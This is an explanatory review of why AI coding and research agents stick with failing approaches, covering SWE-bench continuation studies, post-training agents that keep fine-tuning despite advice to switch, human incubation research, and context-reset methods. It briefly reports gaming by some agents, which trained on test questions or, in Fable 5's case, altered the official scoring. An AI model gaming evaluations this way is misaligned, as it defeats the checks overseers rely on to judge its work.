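In a failed run, the losses at each step add up to the agent's initial chance of success. Nearly all of the loss may occur at one step, or it may be spread over many. Some loss is bound to appear, as with the failed mathematics solutions, so the important question is where it occurs.

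Shen and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B, a medium-sized open model, eight times on each of 150 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They studied failed runs on tasks that the agent had solved between two and six times. They made eight continuations at regular checkpoints and up to 32 on each side of a large drop, giving each continuation only the steps left from the original limit of 100. They made about 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs.

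#### A harmless search that lost the run

In one bug, the charting library matplotlib ignored the spacing between groups of charts. At step 5, the agent read the code for the relevant class, `SubFigure`, and nine of the 32 continuations from there succeeded. At step 6, it decided that another class, `GridSpec`, must handle the spacing, and searched for it. None of the 32 continuations from this point succeeded. The agent first edited code at step 23, and the first error message or failing test after that edit appeared at step 31.

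The search at step 6 changed no files, so the second set of continuations differed from the first only in having one step fewer and in the text the model could see (the agent's new idea, its search command and the result). This is probably the closest these experiments come to showing that an agent committed to a wrong approach because of what it had written itself. The search result might also have misled the agent, and Shen and colleagues did not test its effect separately.

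If the two steps were equally promising, a drop from 9 successes in 32 tries to 0 in 32 would happen by chance about once in a thousand times, but it is weaker evidence when researchers pick the largest drop out of many. Success may also have still been possible after the drop, since 0 in 32 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%. When Shen and colleagues repeated the checkpoints with a full 100 steps for every continuation, the largest drop in this run moved from step 6 to step 41. Some continuations from as late as step 40 must therefore have succeeded, so the agent could apparently still recover if it had more time.

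#### Sudden and gradual losses

In 17 of the 47 failures, including the matplotlib run, a single drop made up at least half of the total loss in the agent's chance of success. In the other 30, the loss was more gradual. In one of these, on a bug in the algebra library SymPy, the chance of success was 6/8 at step 5, then dwindled over about twenty steps while the agent pursued a wrong idea about where an invalid number came from. An agent in this kind of run could still have changed its mind at many points, but became a little less likely to do so each time.

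The largest drop typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit, usually on a step where the agent was only reading. The 28% figure is close to Zhao and colleagues' finding that the median decisive error occurs at step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps. The two studies used different tasks and very different methods, so their agreement makes it more believable that many failures are largely decided early.

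They agree less on whether anyone can find the exact step by reading. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. Only seven of the 162 marks fell on the step or short interval where the agent's chance of success dropped most, and at about two thirds of the marked steps it did not drop at all. A human reader did little better, with two out of 23. In the matplotlib run, three of the models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. OpenAI's o3 chose step 49, where a test passed.

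This casts some doubt on Zhao and colleagues' step numbers, which also come from reading. Their two readers agreed closely, but both had started from the same AI draft. Shen and colleagues' measured steps are uncertain too. In their own simulation, the procedure found exactly the right step in only 28% of cases, mainly because a gradual loss has no single decisive step.

### Opening habits that don't change with the task

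If the outcome of many runs is decided early, an agent's first steps matter. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that, among their 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68). Spending more of the first ten steps on editing was associated with solving fewer tasks (−0.78).

Each agent began every task in much the same way. An agent built on Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both small and large repairs, while one built on Claude 4 Sonnet always waited until about step 9.5. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on testing and weaker ones 12–19%, regardless of the size of the repair. These habits seem to come mostly from the model. The same model did almost the same amount of testing in two frameworks, although one had 350 characters of instructions and the other had 5,602.

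Mehtiyev and Assunção measured a task's difficulty here by the number of lines in the known fix. This is a poor measure, because some of the bugs that no agent solved have very short fixes. An agent also can't know the length of the fix when it starts, so it's not obvious that a good agent should start differently on tasks with longer fixes. But the study found that all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, so the agents did adjust how long they worked, even if they didn't adjust how they started.

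The correlations don't show that early editing causes failure, because better models may both read before editing and write better repairs. In one comparison, GPT-4 found the right file but had trouble mostly with making the repair. Its edits caused 28 syntax errors, and it never ran the project's tests.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) found similar evidence in ordinary use, across 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents. When an agent misdiagnosed the state of a project, the most common cause was acting before it had gathered enough information (41% of cases). Some systems therefore hold back edits until the agent has examined enough of the code, as in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026). But in most of Shen and colleagues' runs, the largest loss came before any edit, and an agent that has settled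 on the wrong class can spend a long time reading about it.

### The same pattern in newer models

*DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 120 real bugs in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The agent gets the code and a report of the failure, and has to name the faulty lines without repairing them. GPT-6 Astra did best, finding 72.6% of the faulty code blocks. Among bugs without a usable crash record, it found 94.8% when the report named the faulty function, but 65.6% when the report named none of the code responsible.

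One bug was in ZooKeeper, which keeps groups of servers in agreement. A server kept old data while the group elected a new leader, and afterwards the servers' data no longer matched. The bug report mentions elections a lot, so agents tended to search the folder that handles them, but the fault was in a shutdown routine elsewhere. In one attempt, GPT-5.3-Codex kept examining how servers synchronise and concluded that the fault was there. In another, it began with similar searches, then also searched for "shutdown" and found the fault.

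Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision and support it with a count of 124 runs. The agent ended up blaming files other than the first two it had opened in only 26 of them (21%). The researchers call these runs late recoveries, although only nine succeeded. The agent moved on from its first two files in 39% of the 44 unsuccessful runs but only 11% of the 80 successful ones, perhaps because the bugs in the unsuccessful runs were harder. The overall figure is low mostly because agents often opened the right file at the start, so the ZooKeeper attempts are better evidence of tunnel vision than the count.

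### Which of these failures are lock-in

Many of these runs don't meet the four conditions set out earlier. The approach was wrong in all five cases below, though in the matplotlib run the agent could probably still have abandoned it. The fifth case is another of the failed runs from Shen and colleagues, on a bug in the machine-learning library scikit-learn. After step 19 of that run, no continuation succeeded, but when they restarted the agent from scratch with the remaining 81 steps, it solved the task seven times out of eight.

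| Case | Better approach within reach | Evidence available to the agent | Lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website in the wrong folder | Probably | Only from step 23 | Not before step 23 |
| Shared folder without `sudo` | Yes, the agent had the rights it needed | Yes, from step 2 | Yes |
| Chart spacing in matplotlib | Sometimes; one of eight restarts succeeded | Unclear before step 31 | Possibly, late in the run |
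| ZooKeeper | Yes, the same model found it in another attempt | Weak, with no test of the diagnosis | Doubtful |
| scikit-learn | Yes, seven of eight restarts succeeded | Unclear | Unclear |

The scikit-learn run is the best proof that a better approach was available, but all four AI judges read it and found no mistake. An error message appeared at step 27, but it may have been unrelated to the diagnosis. A run can become impossible to recover, even when the task is easy to solve from the start, without containing any evidence that the agent could fairly be blamed for ignoring.

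A wrong belief doesn't always make the whole approach wrong. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning of four open models on 100 difficult programming tasks. Two thirds of the 188 failed patches contained a fault they could trace to a false belief about the code, the requirements or the repair. When they told the agent what was true just before it submitted its work, it repaired the fault in 89% of cases, typically by changing 13 lines of a patch of about 100.

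So the agents could make these repairs once they knew the facts. But repairs that small usually correct a detail, which suggests that most of these agents had a workable approach with a mistake in it. Correcting a single belief solved the whole task only 11.5% of the time, partly because the patches had other faults. False beliefs also appeared in 96.7% of the successful runs, so finding one in a failed run does little to explain the failure.

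For Terminal-Bench, only a rough estimate of lock-in is possible. The best candidates are the 39% of failed runs in which the agent repaired the wrong problem or repeated the same approach, though some of these agents would have lacked the skill to do better. Across all failures, 57.9% of decisive errors came from misusing available information. If the same share applies to these runs, about 23% of all failed runs would count as lock-in. The share may well differ in these runs, and Zhao and colleagues did not restart the agents to find out which could have solved the task.

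## Why AI research agents keep their first training strategy

Finding out which of those agents were locked in would require stopping a run partway, making the agent try a different approach, and comparing the result with what it did when left alone. Lim and colleagues did this with agents that train language models, and also measured how often such agents change strategy without intervention.

### Ten hours to train a model

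*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small language model that has learned only to continue text, one H100 graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. The agent must raise the model's score on one test, such as GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval or AIME 2025. It gets no starter code or training data, and it may use almost any method except training on the test questions or substituting another model.

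Agents usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. They either update the whole model or freeze it and train a small add-on, which needs less memory. Lim and colleagues count these two kinds of SFT as different strategies. Another option is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and receives rewards for correct answers.

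In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model that solved none of the 20 HumanEval problems it tried. The agent started SFT on 203,178 examples, but the command timed out with about four hours left. It then trained on 20,000 examples, which brought the model to 28.7%, and on 30,000, which brought it to 37.3%. The agent recovered well from the timeout, but it changed only how it ran SFT and kept the same strategy.

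### Defaults that follow the agent

Lim and colleagues analysed 1,338 of these runs, covering seven tests, four base models and three agent frameworks. In 900 of them, the agent started at least one round of training. The table shows how the agents usually began and how often they changed strategy between rounds.

| Framework | Usual first strategy | Share of runs starting with it | Changes of strategy |
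|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | SFT of the whole model | 71.9% | 54 of 1,203 (4.5%) |
| Codex CLI | SFT of an add-on | 89.5% | 15 of 943 (1.6%) |
| OpenCode | SFT of the whole model | 66.4% | 5 of 1,411 (0.4%) |
| All | | 76.7% | 74 of 3,557 (2.1%) |

(The shares cover the 814 runs in which the researchers could identify the first strategy.)

The default strategy depended on the agent, not the task. In all 28 combinations of test and base model, Claude Code chose whole-model SFT more often than Codex CLI did, and Codex CLI chose the add-on more often. It is less clear whether the habit comes from the model or the framework, because Codex CLI ran OpenAI's models and Claude Code mostly ran Anthropic's. In a smaller set of runs, Claude Code ran GLM-5.2, a model from another company, which used whole-model SFT in all 24 of its successful training rounds.

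The two defaults are also more alike than they look from the percentages, since both train a model to imitate examples. Rank and colleagues found that every agent relied mainly on SFT. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added RL most often, in 33% of tasks, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both always used RL as a second stage after SFT, following a published recipe. Some of these agents may have planned the second stage from the start, so a recorded change of strategy isn't necessarily a response to failure.

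The 2.1% is probably a slight undercount, because Lim and colleagues often could not tell where the training data came from. They found 38 changes of data source, which is 2.7% of the 1,401 transitions where they could tell, and about 1% of all transitions. The 35 changes of algorithm came from only 16 runs, and 15 of the changes were returns to SFT.

Switching training strategies had mixed results. In one run, a model's win rate on a writing test rose from about 8% to 16.7% after the agent moved from supervised fine-tuning to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In another run, the same change lowered the score on a similar test from 0.539 to 0.478.

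These counts allow a first check of the prediction from the chess experiments that agents are more likely to keep an approach after partial success than after plain failure. Claude Code changed strategy most often on the two tests where its models scored lowest, AIME 2025 (10.6% of transitions) and the writing test (10.9%). It never changed strategy on a test of calling software functions, where its models averaged 86%. Codex CLI shows the same pattern at lower rates. But Claude Code changed strategy in only 2.3% of transitions on a set of hard science questions, where its models did little better than guessing. Switching may also have been most common on AIME 2025 and the writing test because they have better-known alternatives to SFT.

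Some of these agents may have started with the best strategy, so a low switch rate doesn't show that they were locked in. Lim and colleagues therefore tried to get agents to switch.

### Experience, computation and a human review

The researchers had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on four GPUs. If agents keep a failing strategy because they lack experience, giving them experience should help. The researchers therefore gave the agent a journal for recording plans and results, a library of advice distilled from 908 documents about training software, and an evaluator. The evaluator was a second copy of the agent that examined each trained model on request and suggested what to do next.

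The average score over three runs rose from 64.7% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 32.0% to 62.8% on HumanEval. Across these tests and AIME 2025, the agent closed 75.1% of the gap between the untrained model and its developer's finished version, compared with 48.6% without the help.

However, the agent didn't change its strategy. Lim and colleagues examined one run per test and found that the agent adopted all 22 of the evaluator's suggestions about execution and none of its 21 suggestions about strategy. On HumanEval, the evaluator recommended RL in 11 of 14 evaluations and wrote "ABANDON FURTHER SFT" in the journal. The agent wrote the programs for RL but never ran them, and trained 14 versions with SFT.

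The 21 refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers counted a repeated suggestion again each time. They come from only three agents, each of which kept to one strategy. Only the AIME run shows that a general preference for SFT can't explain all the refusals. That agent was already using RL, and it turned down three suggestions to add a stage of SFT first. Its commitment to what it had started probably matters as well.

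Agents that used more computation spent the extra on refining the strategy they already had, which is evidence against the second possible explanation, a shortage of computation. Agents with the journal, library and evaluator used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as agents without them. On GSM8K, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the tokens, and the last 11 million or so added 2.1 points. On AIME 2025, about 14 million extra tokens led to one more solved problem.

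This is the weakest of the three tests because Lim and colleagues tracked how many tokens the agents used but did not vary the amount separately from the other help. More thought when choosing a strategy might still make a difference.

In the third test, a person reviewed the agent's plan before training began. The agent proposed SFT on 10,000 to 30,000 examples for AIME 2025. The reviewer asked it to use SFT only briefly, to teach the answer format, and then switch to RL. The agent revised its plan, found that the model could already produce the format, and went straight to RL. It reached its best score within the first few rounds of training. After that, it adjusted the same few settings back and forth, mostly scored zero, and never went back to its best version. The review changed the agent's initial strategy, but the agent still kept using RL after it stopped working.

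### An instruction to switch and a request to reconsider

Lim and colleagues then took one finished run for each test and restarted it twice from the same point partway through. In one branch, they told the agent to switch to a particular alternative strategy. In the other, they asked it to reconsider its strategy without naming an alternative. Each branch had only the time left in the original run at that point.

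| What happened after the branch point | GSM8K | HumanEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own continuation | 47.76% | 52.0% | 0 of 30 |
| Request to reconsider | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1 of 30 |
| Instruction to switch | 65.20% | 62.8% | 2 of 30 |

In the GSM8K run, the agent used SFT to fix the format of the model's answers, then trained five more versions with SFT. The instructed branch started after the first version, used RL with a reward for the right number, and gained 17.44 points. On HumanEval, the agent first trained the model on programs it had written that passed when run, then used RL with automatic tests as the reward. On AIME 2025, the original run was still at zero after a four-hour stage of SFT and four more rounds. The instructed branch switched to RL and finished in about three and a half of the nearly five hours left.

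All three agents that were only asked to reconsider decided to keep supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and changed the data, formatting or settings. One of them switched from whole-model SFT to training an add-on, which counts as a change of strategy under the study's labels, but only because an earlier job was still occupying the processors.

Lim and colleagues conclude that the step agents miss is deciding to reopen a strategy and try another. The contrast between the two branches supports this, but the branches differ in two ways. In one branch, the agent was given a specific alternative and also had no choice about trying it. The evaluator's suggestions help separate the effects of these two differences.

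| | Agent may decline | Agent has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative named | Evaluator's suggestions: none adopted in three runs | Instruction to switch: followed in all three |
| No alternative named | Request to reconsider: SFT kept in all three | Not tested |

The evaluator had repeatedly named RL on HumanEval without effect, so naming an alternative isn't enough. Being required to switch seems to matter more, although an agent may also give more weight to a person than to another copy of itself. An order to change strategy that lets the agent choose the new one remains untested. Testing it would show whether agents only need to be told to switch, or whether they also need someone to choose the new strategy for them, as the researchers did.

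### How much of the gain came from strategy

The split of a run's shortfall into strategy and execution, introduced earlier, shows what the forks leave open. On GSM8K, the best possible score V\* is at least 65.20, because the instructed branch reached it, so the agent's own continuation fell short by at least 17.44 points. Its shortfall is

V\* − 47.76 = [V\* − V\*(SFT)] + [V\*(SFT) − 47.76]

where V\*(SFT) is the best score that SFT can reach with any settings. If that is about 48, nearly all of the 17.44 points are a loss from strategy. If it is 65 or more, the agent could have gained all of them by using SFT better.

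Other runs point to the second reading. Three ordinary runs by the same agent on the same model averaged 64.7%. In one GSM8K run that Lim and colleagues describe, four versions of SFT brought the score to 65% within four hours. On HumanEval, an agent noted in its journal that SFT had levelled off at 102 or 103 of the 164 problems. The instructed branch, which used RL, also solved 103.

The forks show that the agents could have done better from the point where their runs were forked. The first condition for lock-in is a wrong approach that no amount of refinement could rescue, and the forks don't show that SFT was one. AIME 2025 is the best candidate, since five rounds of SFT had solved no problems, but the gain there was only two problems. If chance alone decided which branch solved each of them, the instructed branch would solve both a quarter of the time. The model also got eight attempts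 at each problem in the instructed branch and only one in the branch that reconsidered, so the two branches' results can't be compared.

The size of the other gains is uncertain as well. On HumanEval, the agent's own continuation and the branch that reconsidered both started from the same checkpoint and kept SFT, but they ended 20.3 points apart, which is more than any gain from switching. Each test had only one fork of each kind, and Lim and colleagues chose the branch points and the alternatives after the original runs had finished, when they could see where progress had stalled. They say the forks show that a better route was reachable, not that switching always helps.

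The behavioural result is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the scores. Three agents kept a stalled strategy when asked to think again, and three carried out a different one when told to.

### When staying makes sense

An agent may have good reasons not to switch. Supervised fine-tuning is a sensible way to start, because untrained models often fail by answering in the wrong format, and Rank and colleagues expect that fixing this alone would raise average scores from 7.5% to around 30%. Reinforcement learning takes hours and can fail completely.

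Suppose that continuing would add g points in the time left, and that switching would add G points if it worked and nothing if it didn't. The agent can always submit its best earlier model, so a failed switch costs only the g points it gave up. If q is the chance that the switch works, switching is better when

qG > g, or q > g / G

Early in a run, continuing with the current strategy might add 20 points and a successful switch might add 17, so the agent should continue. Later, when continuing would add only 2 points, switching is worth trying if it has more than a 12% chance of working. After several rounds with no gain, almost any chance of success justifies trying a switch. Persistence is therefore reasonable at first but becomes harder to defend as the gains shrink, which is when the agents in the forks reaffirmed their plans.

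The gains shrink sooner on some tasks than on others. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks. All six used the same model (GPT-5.4) and had 100 experiments per run. The simplest agent kept a change only if it immediately raised the score. Its average improvement was 0.192 of the possible range, almost the same as that of the best agent, which explored a branching tree of solutions and averaged 0.193. The number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was almost uncorrelated with its results.

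The simple agent did best where small changes often helped and fell to sixth place where they rarely did. Although it kept only improvements, it was not limited to small changes, and its programs moved further from the starting code than those of most of its rivals. The study is therefore a good argument against variety for its own sake, but it is less informative about whether an agent should keep a stalled strategy.

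### Newer models and other kinds of research

Lim and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 out of their controlled experiments because these models gave erratic results or trained on test questions. Excluding models that trained on test questions is sound, but excluding erratic ones may have removed agents less prone to lock-in, since an agent that switches strategy more often would probably also have more variable scores. In six preliminary runs, Fable 5 sometimes did well, scoring 54.3% on HumanEval against an average of 32.0% for Opus 4.6. In another run it spent about 72% of its time diagnosing slow training, and in some runs it altered the official scoring. Six runs are too few to show whether Fable 5 is less prone to lock-in. *PostTrainBench* isn't an independent replication, since Lim and colleagues took their 1,338 runs from it.

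The closest study to this question is *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research. It tested agents based on GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.5 on 13 open-ended problems, from packing shapes to designing a compact image classifier, in runs that lasted from hours to days. On one programming problem, eight runs of the same agent ended with best scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computation.

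To see whether the runs differed in approach, the researchers had a language model judge which of two solutions was more like a third, and used many such judgements to map the solutions. Each run's solutions mostly stayed in one region of the map. After the first quarter of the budget, no ordinary run on the shape-packing problem moved more than 4.4 times the typical distance between consecutive submissions.

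This evidence is stronger than Lim and colleagues' in one respect, because the high-scoring runs show that the same agent could find a better solution without human help. Some runs may still have stayed in their starting region because it was the best one. Another limitation is that a language model made the similarity judgements, although the map correctly predicted 85% of the judgements that the researchers had held back.

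When research has no score to improve, an agent may abandon its early approaches quickly instead of keeping them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Those papers' authors reviewed both results and rejected them. One agent had to find a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. It tried six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such detector could exist.

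The agent never reversed that decision. Ten rounds of AI reviews recommended rejection, and the agent responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats. It could have started over with subagents that had no knowledge of the failed work, but it rarely did. It had given up too easily at first, and then it kept to that decision too long. Whether this is lock-in is uncertain, because nobody showed that the agent could have answered the question, and Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether the cause was lock-in or a lack of creativity. The task also required a paper, and a negative result was an easy way to produce one. When they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent most of its money trying different hypotheses and had little left to develop one.

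The program that runs an agent can also make the agent look committed to an approach. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent through about 100 experiments on the design of an image classifier over ten weeks. After each experiment, the agent had to keep the change if the score improved and undo it otherwise. Near the end, it repeatedly wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different design, but then proposed another variation on the current one. It never returned to a branch it had discarded.

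Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of this to the rule, which penalizes any new design that doesn't beat a well-tuned one on its first try. An earlier plateau of 29 experiments had ended when people gave the agent access to research papers and let it change the code more freely. The share of experiments that changed code, and not just settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Because several things changed at once in a single run, the result can't show which of them mattered. Lim and colleagues' agents kept their strategy without such a rule, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of long-running research agents, found that the weakest part of the process varies with the model and the task, which is a reason not to expect a single cause.

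### Research agents that change course

Some research agents leave a failing approach when the program around them makes the choice explicit. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) built a system that has a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, choose what to do after every round of experiments. The model can start a new line from the original code, add something new to the best solution so far, refine that solution, or stop. The system gives the model a log of all earlier rounds and requires it to give reasons for its choice.

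On a forecasting task, three rounds based on well-known designs failed to beat the original code. In the fourth, the model reviewed these failures and set a new goal of using the relationships between the data series. This brought the first improvement, lowering the error from 0.4382 to 0.4226, and later rounds lowered it to 0.4172. The model chose the new goal, but the program's rules also helped by requiring every round to start from the original code until something beat it.

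The model had more freedom on CIFAR-100, an image-recognition task. It improved one design for three rounds and failed to extend it in the fourth. It then started three new lines of work, although the rules required a switch only after three failed extensions in a row. None of the new lines beat the old design. In the last three rounds, when the rules no longer allowed new lines, the model returned to the old design and raised its accuracy from 83.91% to 84.63%. The model had recognised a stall and acted on it. The switch took up three of the ten rounds but lost no earlier progress, because the system had kept the best solution.

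A program can also trigger the switch. Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts by keeping only changes that improve the score, then explores several branches once the score has stopped rising for a set number of experiments. Its average improvement was 0.208, the highest of the seven agents. The lead is small, and they designed the agent after seeing how the others did on the same 18 tasks.

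Wang and colleagues also tested how much of its history the model needs to decide well. On the forecasting task, the final error was 0.4299 with no history, 0.4244 with only the last round, and 0.4172 with the full history. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose in the same order, from 83.71% to 84.01% and then 84.63%. However, the model without history also couldn't see the best solution so far, so it began every round from the original code. The comparison therefore can't separate the value of remembering failures from the value of building on a success, which weakens it as evidence against the idea that an agent's own record holds it to a bad approach.

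## Breaks, forgetting and fresh starts

If an agent's own record keeps it on a bad approach, clearing that record should help. People can't clear their memories, but they can put a problem aside and return to it later, which psychologists call incubation.

### How much a break helps people

The cheap necklace problem suits this question because its obvious approach almost works. The solver gets four chains of three links and has to join them into one closed necklace for at most 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. The obvious move is to join two chains end to end. Like the good-but-not-best chess move, this looks like progress, since it makes half the necklace for 5 cents, but finishing the necklace this way takes four joins and costs 20 cents in total. The solution is to open all three links of one chain for 6 cents and use them to join the other three chains for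 9.

*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* (Henok, Vallée-Tourangeau and Vallée-Tourangeau, 2018) describes an early experiment by Silveira, who interrupted people after they had got stuck on this problem. Of those who took a four-hour break, 81% solved it, compared with 38% of those who went straight back to work. People who took the break got their earlier notes back afterwards, and they could have thought about the problem from time to time during the break.

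Henok and colleagues had students return to the problem after two weeks. The students did better than before, but they all had the break, so the second try alone might explain the improvement. When the researchers changed the format between sessions, only students who came back to real metal chains improved. Those who moved from metal chains to pen and paper did not, so the break wasn't enough by itself.

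Most breaks help less than Silveira's did. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined earlier experiments and found that breaks helped on average. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, reports that the average effect across those 117 studies was d = 0.29, which means that average scores were 0.29 standard deviations higher with a break than without one. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who took a break would beat about 61% of people who worked straight through.

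Breaks helped more with open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, than with puzzles that have one solution. Lock-in is more like the puzzles, so 0.29 is probably too high an estimate of how much a break would help with it. The benefit was larger when people had worked on the problem for longer before the break, and smaller when they did something demanding during it. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest.

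*Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a newer meta-analysis of 52 studies, found a somewhat larger average effect of d = 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). Unlike Sio and Ormerod, Liu and colleagues found that the difficulty of the task during the break made no difference.

Some recent experiments found no benefit from a break. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* (Du, Gordon and Tolmie, 2025) cites two, from 2021 and 2024, that filled the break with the same kind of easy task as an influential 2012 experiment but did not reproduce its benefit. *Some effects of sex and culture on creativity, no effect of incubation* (Kazemian, Borhani and colleagues, 2024) reports another. In Du and colleagues' own study, the 85 participants thought of more uses for objects after a 15-minute break, especially for objects they had already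 worked on, but again there was no comparison group without a break.

### What happens during a break

Short laboratory breaks are unlikely to help just because people keep thinking about the problem during them. If people did, they should do worse at the task they were given for the break. Gilhooly and his co-workers found no such loss when they compared people who solved anagrams or rotated shapes in their heads during a break with people who did only those tasks. Continued thinking could still explain the benefit of Silveira's four-hour break.

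Another explanation is that the mind works on the problem unconsciously during a break. The best evidence comes from breaks that start as soon as people have read the instructions, before they do any work. These breaks also improve performance, and in one of Gilhooly's experiments on unusual uses they helped more than later breaks. People have not yet had time to become attached to a bad idea, so forgetting one can't explain the gain.

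Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, also favour unconscious work as the reason breaks help. They describe an experiment in which people could process strings of digits step by step or use a hidden shortcut, much as in Luchins's puzzles. After some practice, participants had eight hours off. Almost 60% of those who slept found the shortcut, compared with 23% of those who stayed awake. Time away from the task can't explain the difference because it was the same for everyone.

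Other experiments support the idea that breaks help by letting people forget misleading information. Smith and Blankenship, whose work Gilhooly reviews, gave people word problems with helpful or misleading cues. People who failed took breaks of different lengths, then retried the problems and tried to recall the cues. Those who had forgotten a misleading cue were more likely to solve the problem, and longer breaks led to more forgetting. A change of context may have a similar effect. In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda associated misleading clues with the context in which people first tried a problem. After a delay, people solved more of the problems they had initially failed to solve, and the gain was larger in a new context.

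Briefly turning attention away from a problem may also be enough for a fresh start. Segal asked people to find the combined area of a square and a parallelogram that overlapped it, which is easy once they see the figure as two triangles that slide together into a rectangle. When people felt stuck, they spent 4 or 12 minutes on a crossword or a newspaper. Both breaks helped, and neither their length nor the activity mattered. If the breaks worked through gradual forgetting, the longer one should have helped more. Segal concluded that turning attention away lets people take a fresh look without having to forget anything.

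These explanations are compatible, and a single break could work in several of these ways.

#### Forgetting on purpose

Gauselmann and Tempel (2024), in *Preventing fixation*, tested forgetting without using a break. They gave 72 German speakers puzzles whose solution was a word that forms a compound with each of three others. For example, the German word for "dog" combines with the words for "hut", "food" and "tax".

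Before each set of four puzzles, participants read 16 words one at a time, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Six of the words were misleading, three for each of two puzzles, and the other two puzzles served as a control. For the dog puzzle, the misleading words were "mountain", "bowl" and "money", each of which goes with one clue but not all three. Half of the participants had to remember the misleading words and the other half had to forget them. The researchers excluded one participant, who remembered the words to be forgotten unusually well.

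| Instruction for the misleading words | Misleading words recalled at the end | Misled puzzles solved | Control puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 41.5% | 27.3% | 43.5% |
| Forget | 15.7% | 36.7% | 37.6% |

Misleading words did almost no harm to people who had tried to forget them. But those people also solved fewer control puzzles, so the two groups did about equally well overall. The difference on the control puzzles could easily be chance. The 9.4-point difference on the puzzles with misleading words would arise by chance only about 3% of the time.

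The experiment had no group that read the words without an instruction, so it can't show whether forgetting the words helped or keeping them in mind for a later test did harm. The forgetting also came before people tried the puzzles, so it prevented fixation rather than curing it.

### What a pause can do for a model

A language model computes nothing between calls. If the program that runs an agent waits four hours and then sends the same text to the same model, every possible reply is as likely as it was before. The model has not worked on the problem unconsciously or forgotten any misleading ideas. Waiting helps only if something outside the model changes, such as a server coming back online.

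The fresh-look explanation doesn't easily apply to agents either. Segal's participants turned their attention away from the problem and then returned to it, but an agent's model already goes back over its whole context at every step.

That leaves forgetting, which for an agent means that somebody has to delete the text. Deletion is more thorough than any forgetting Gauselmann and Tempel's participants could manage, but it can also remove far more than the misleading idea. A fresh start clears the context and begins again from the original task, so the agent loses everything useful it has learned about the problem along with its mistaken diagnosis.

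### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how 18 models did when they repeatedly debugged their own programs, and then tried fresh starts with some of them. The models worked on HumanEval. Each had up to six attempts at a problem, one to write the program and five to debug it. Adnan and Kuhn modelled the effectiveness of debugging as an exponential decline:

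E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of debugging attempts, E₀ is the initial effectiveness, and λ is the rate of decline. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, λ was 0.9692, so each attempt was about 38% as effective as the one before (e^(−0.9692) ≈ 0.38).

The restart point is the number of attempts after which effectiveness has fallen by a chosen percentage θ:

t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the predicted loss reaches 50% after ln 2 / 0.9692 = 0.72 debugging attempts and 80% after ln 5 / 0.9692 = 1.66. Adnan and Kuhn round these up, so the model restarts after one or two attempts, when the predicted loss is 62% or 86%. At the restart, the program deletes the conversation and gives the model only the original problem. The total number of attempts is still six.

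The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% loss | Restart at 80% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3 | 62.8 | 57.3 |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5 | 72.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3 | 86.6 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 90.2 |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 91.5 |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.3 |
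| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2 | 95.1 | 94.5 |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5 | 93.9 | 95.1 |

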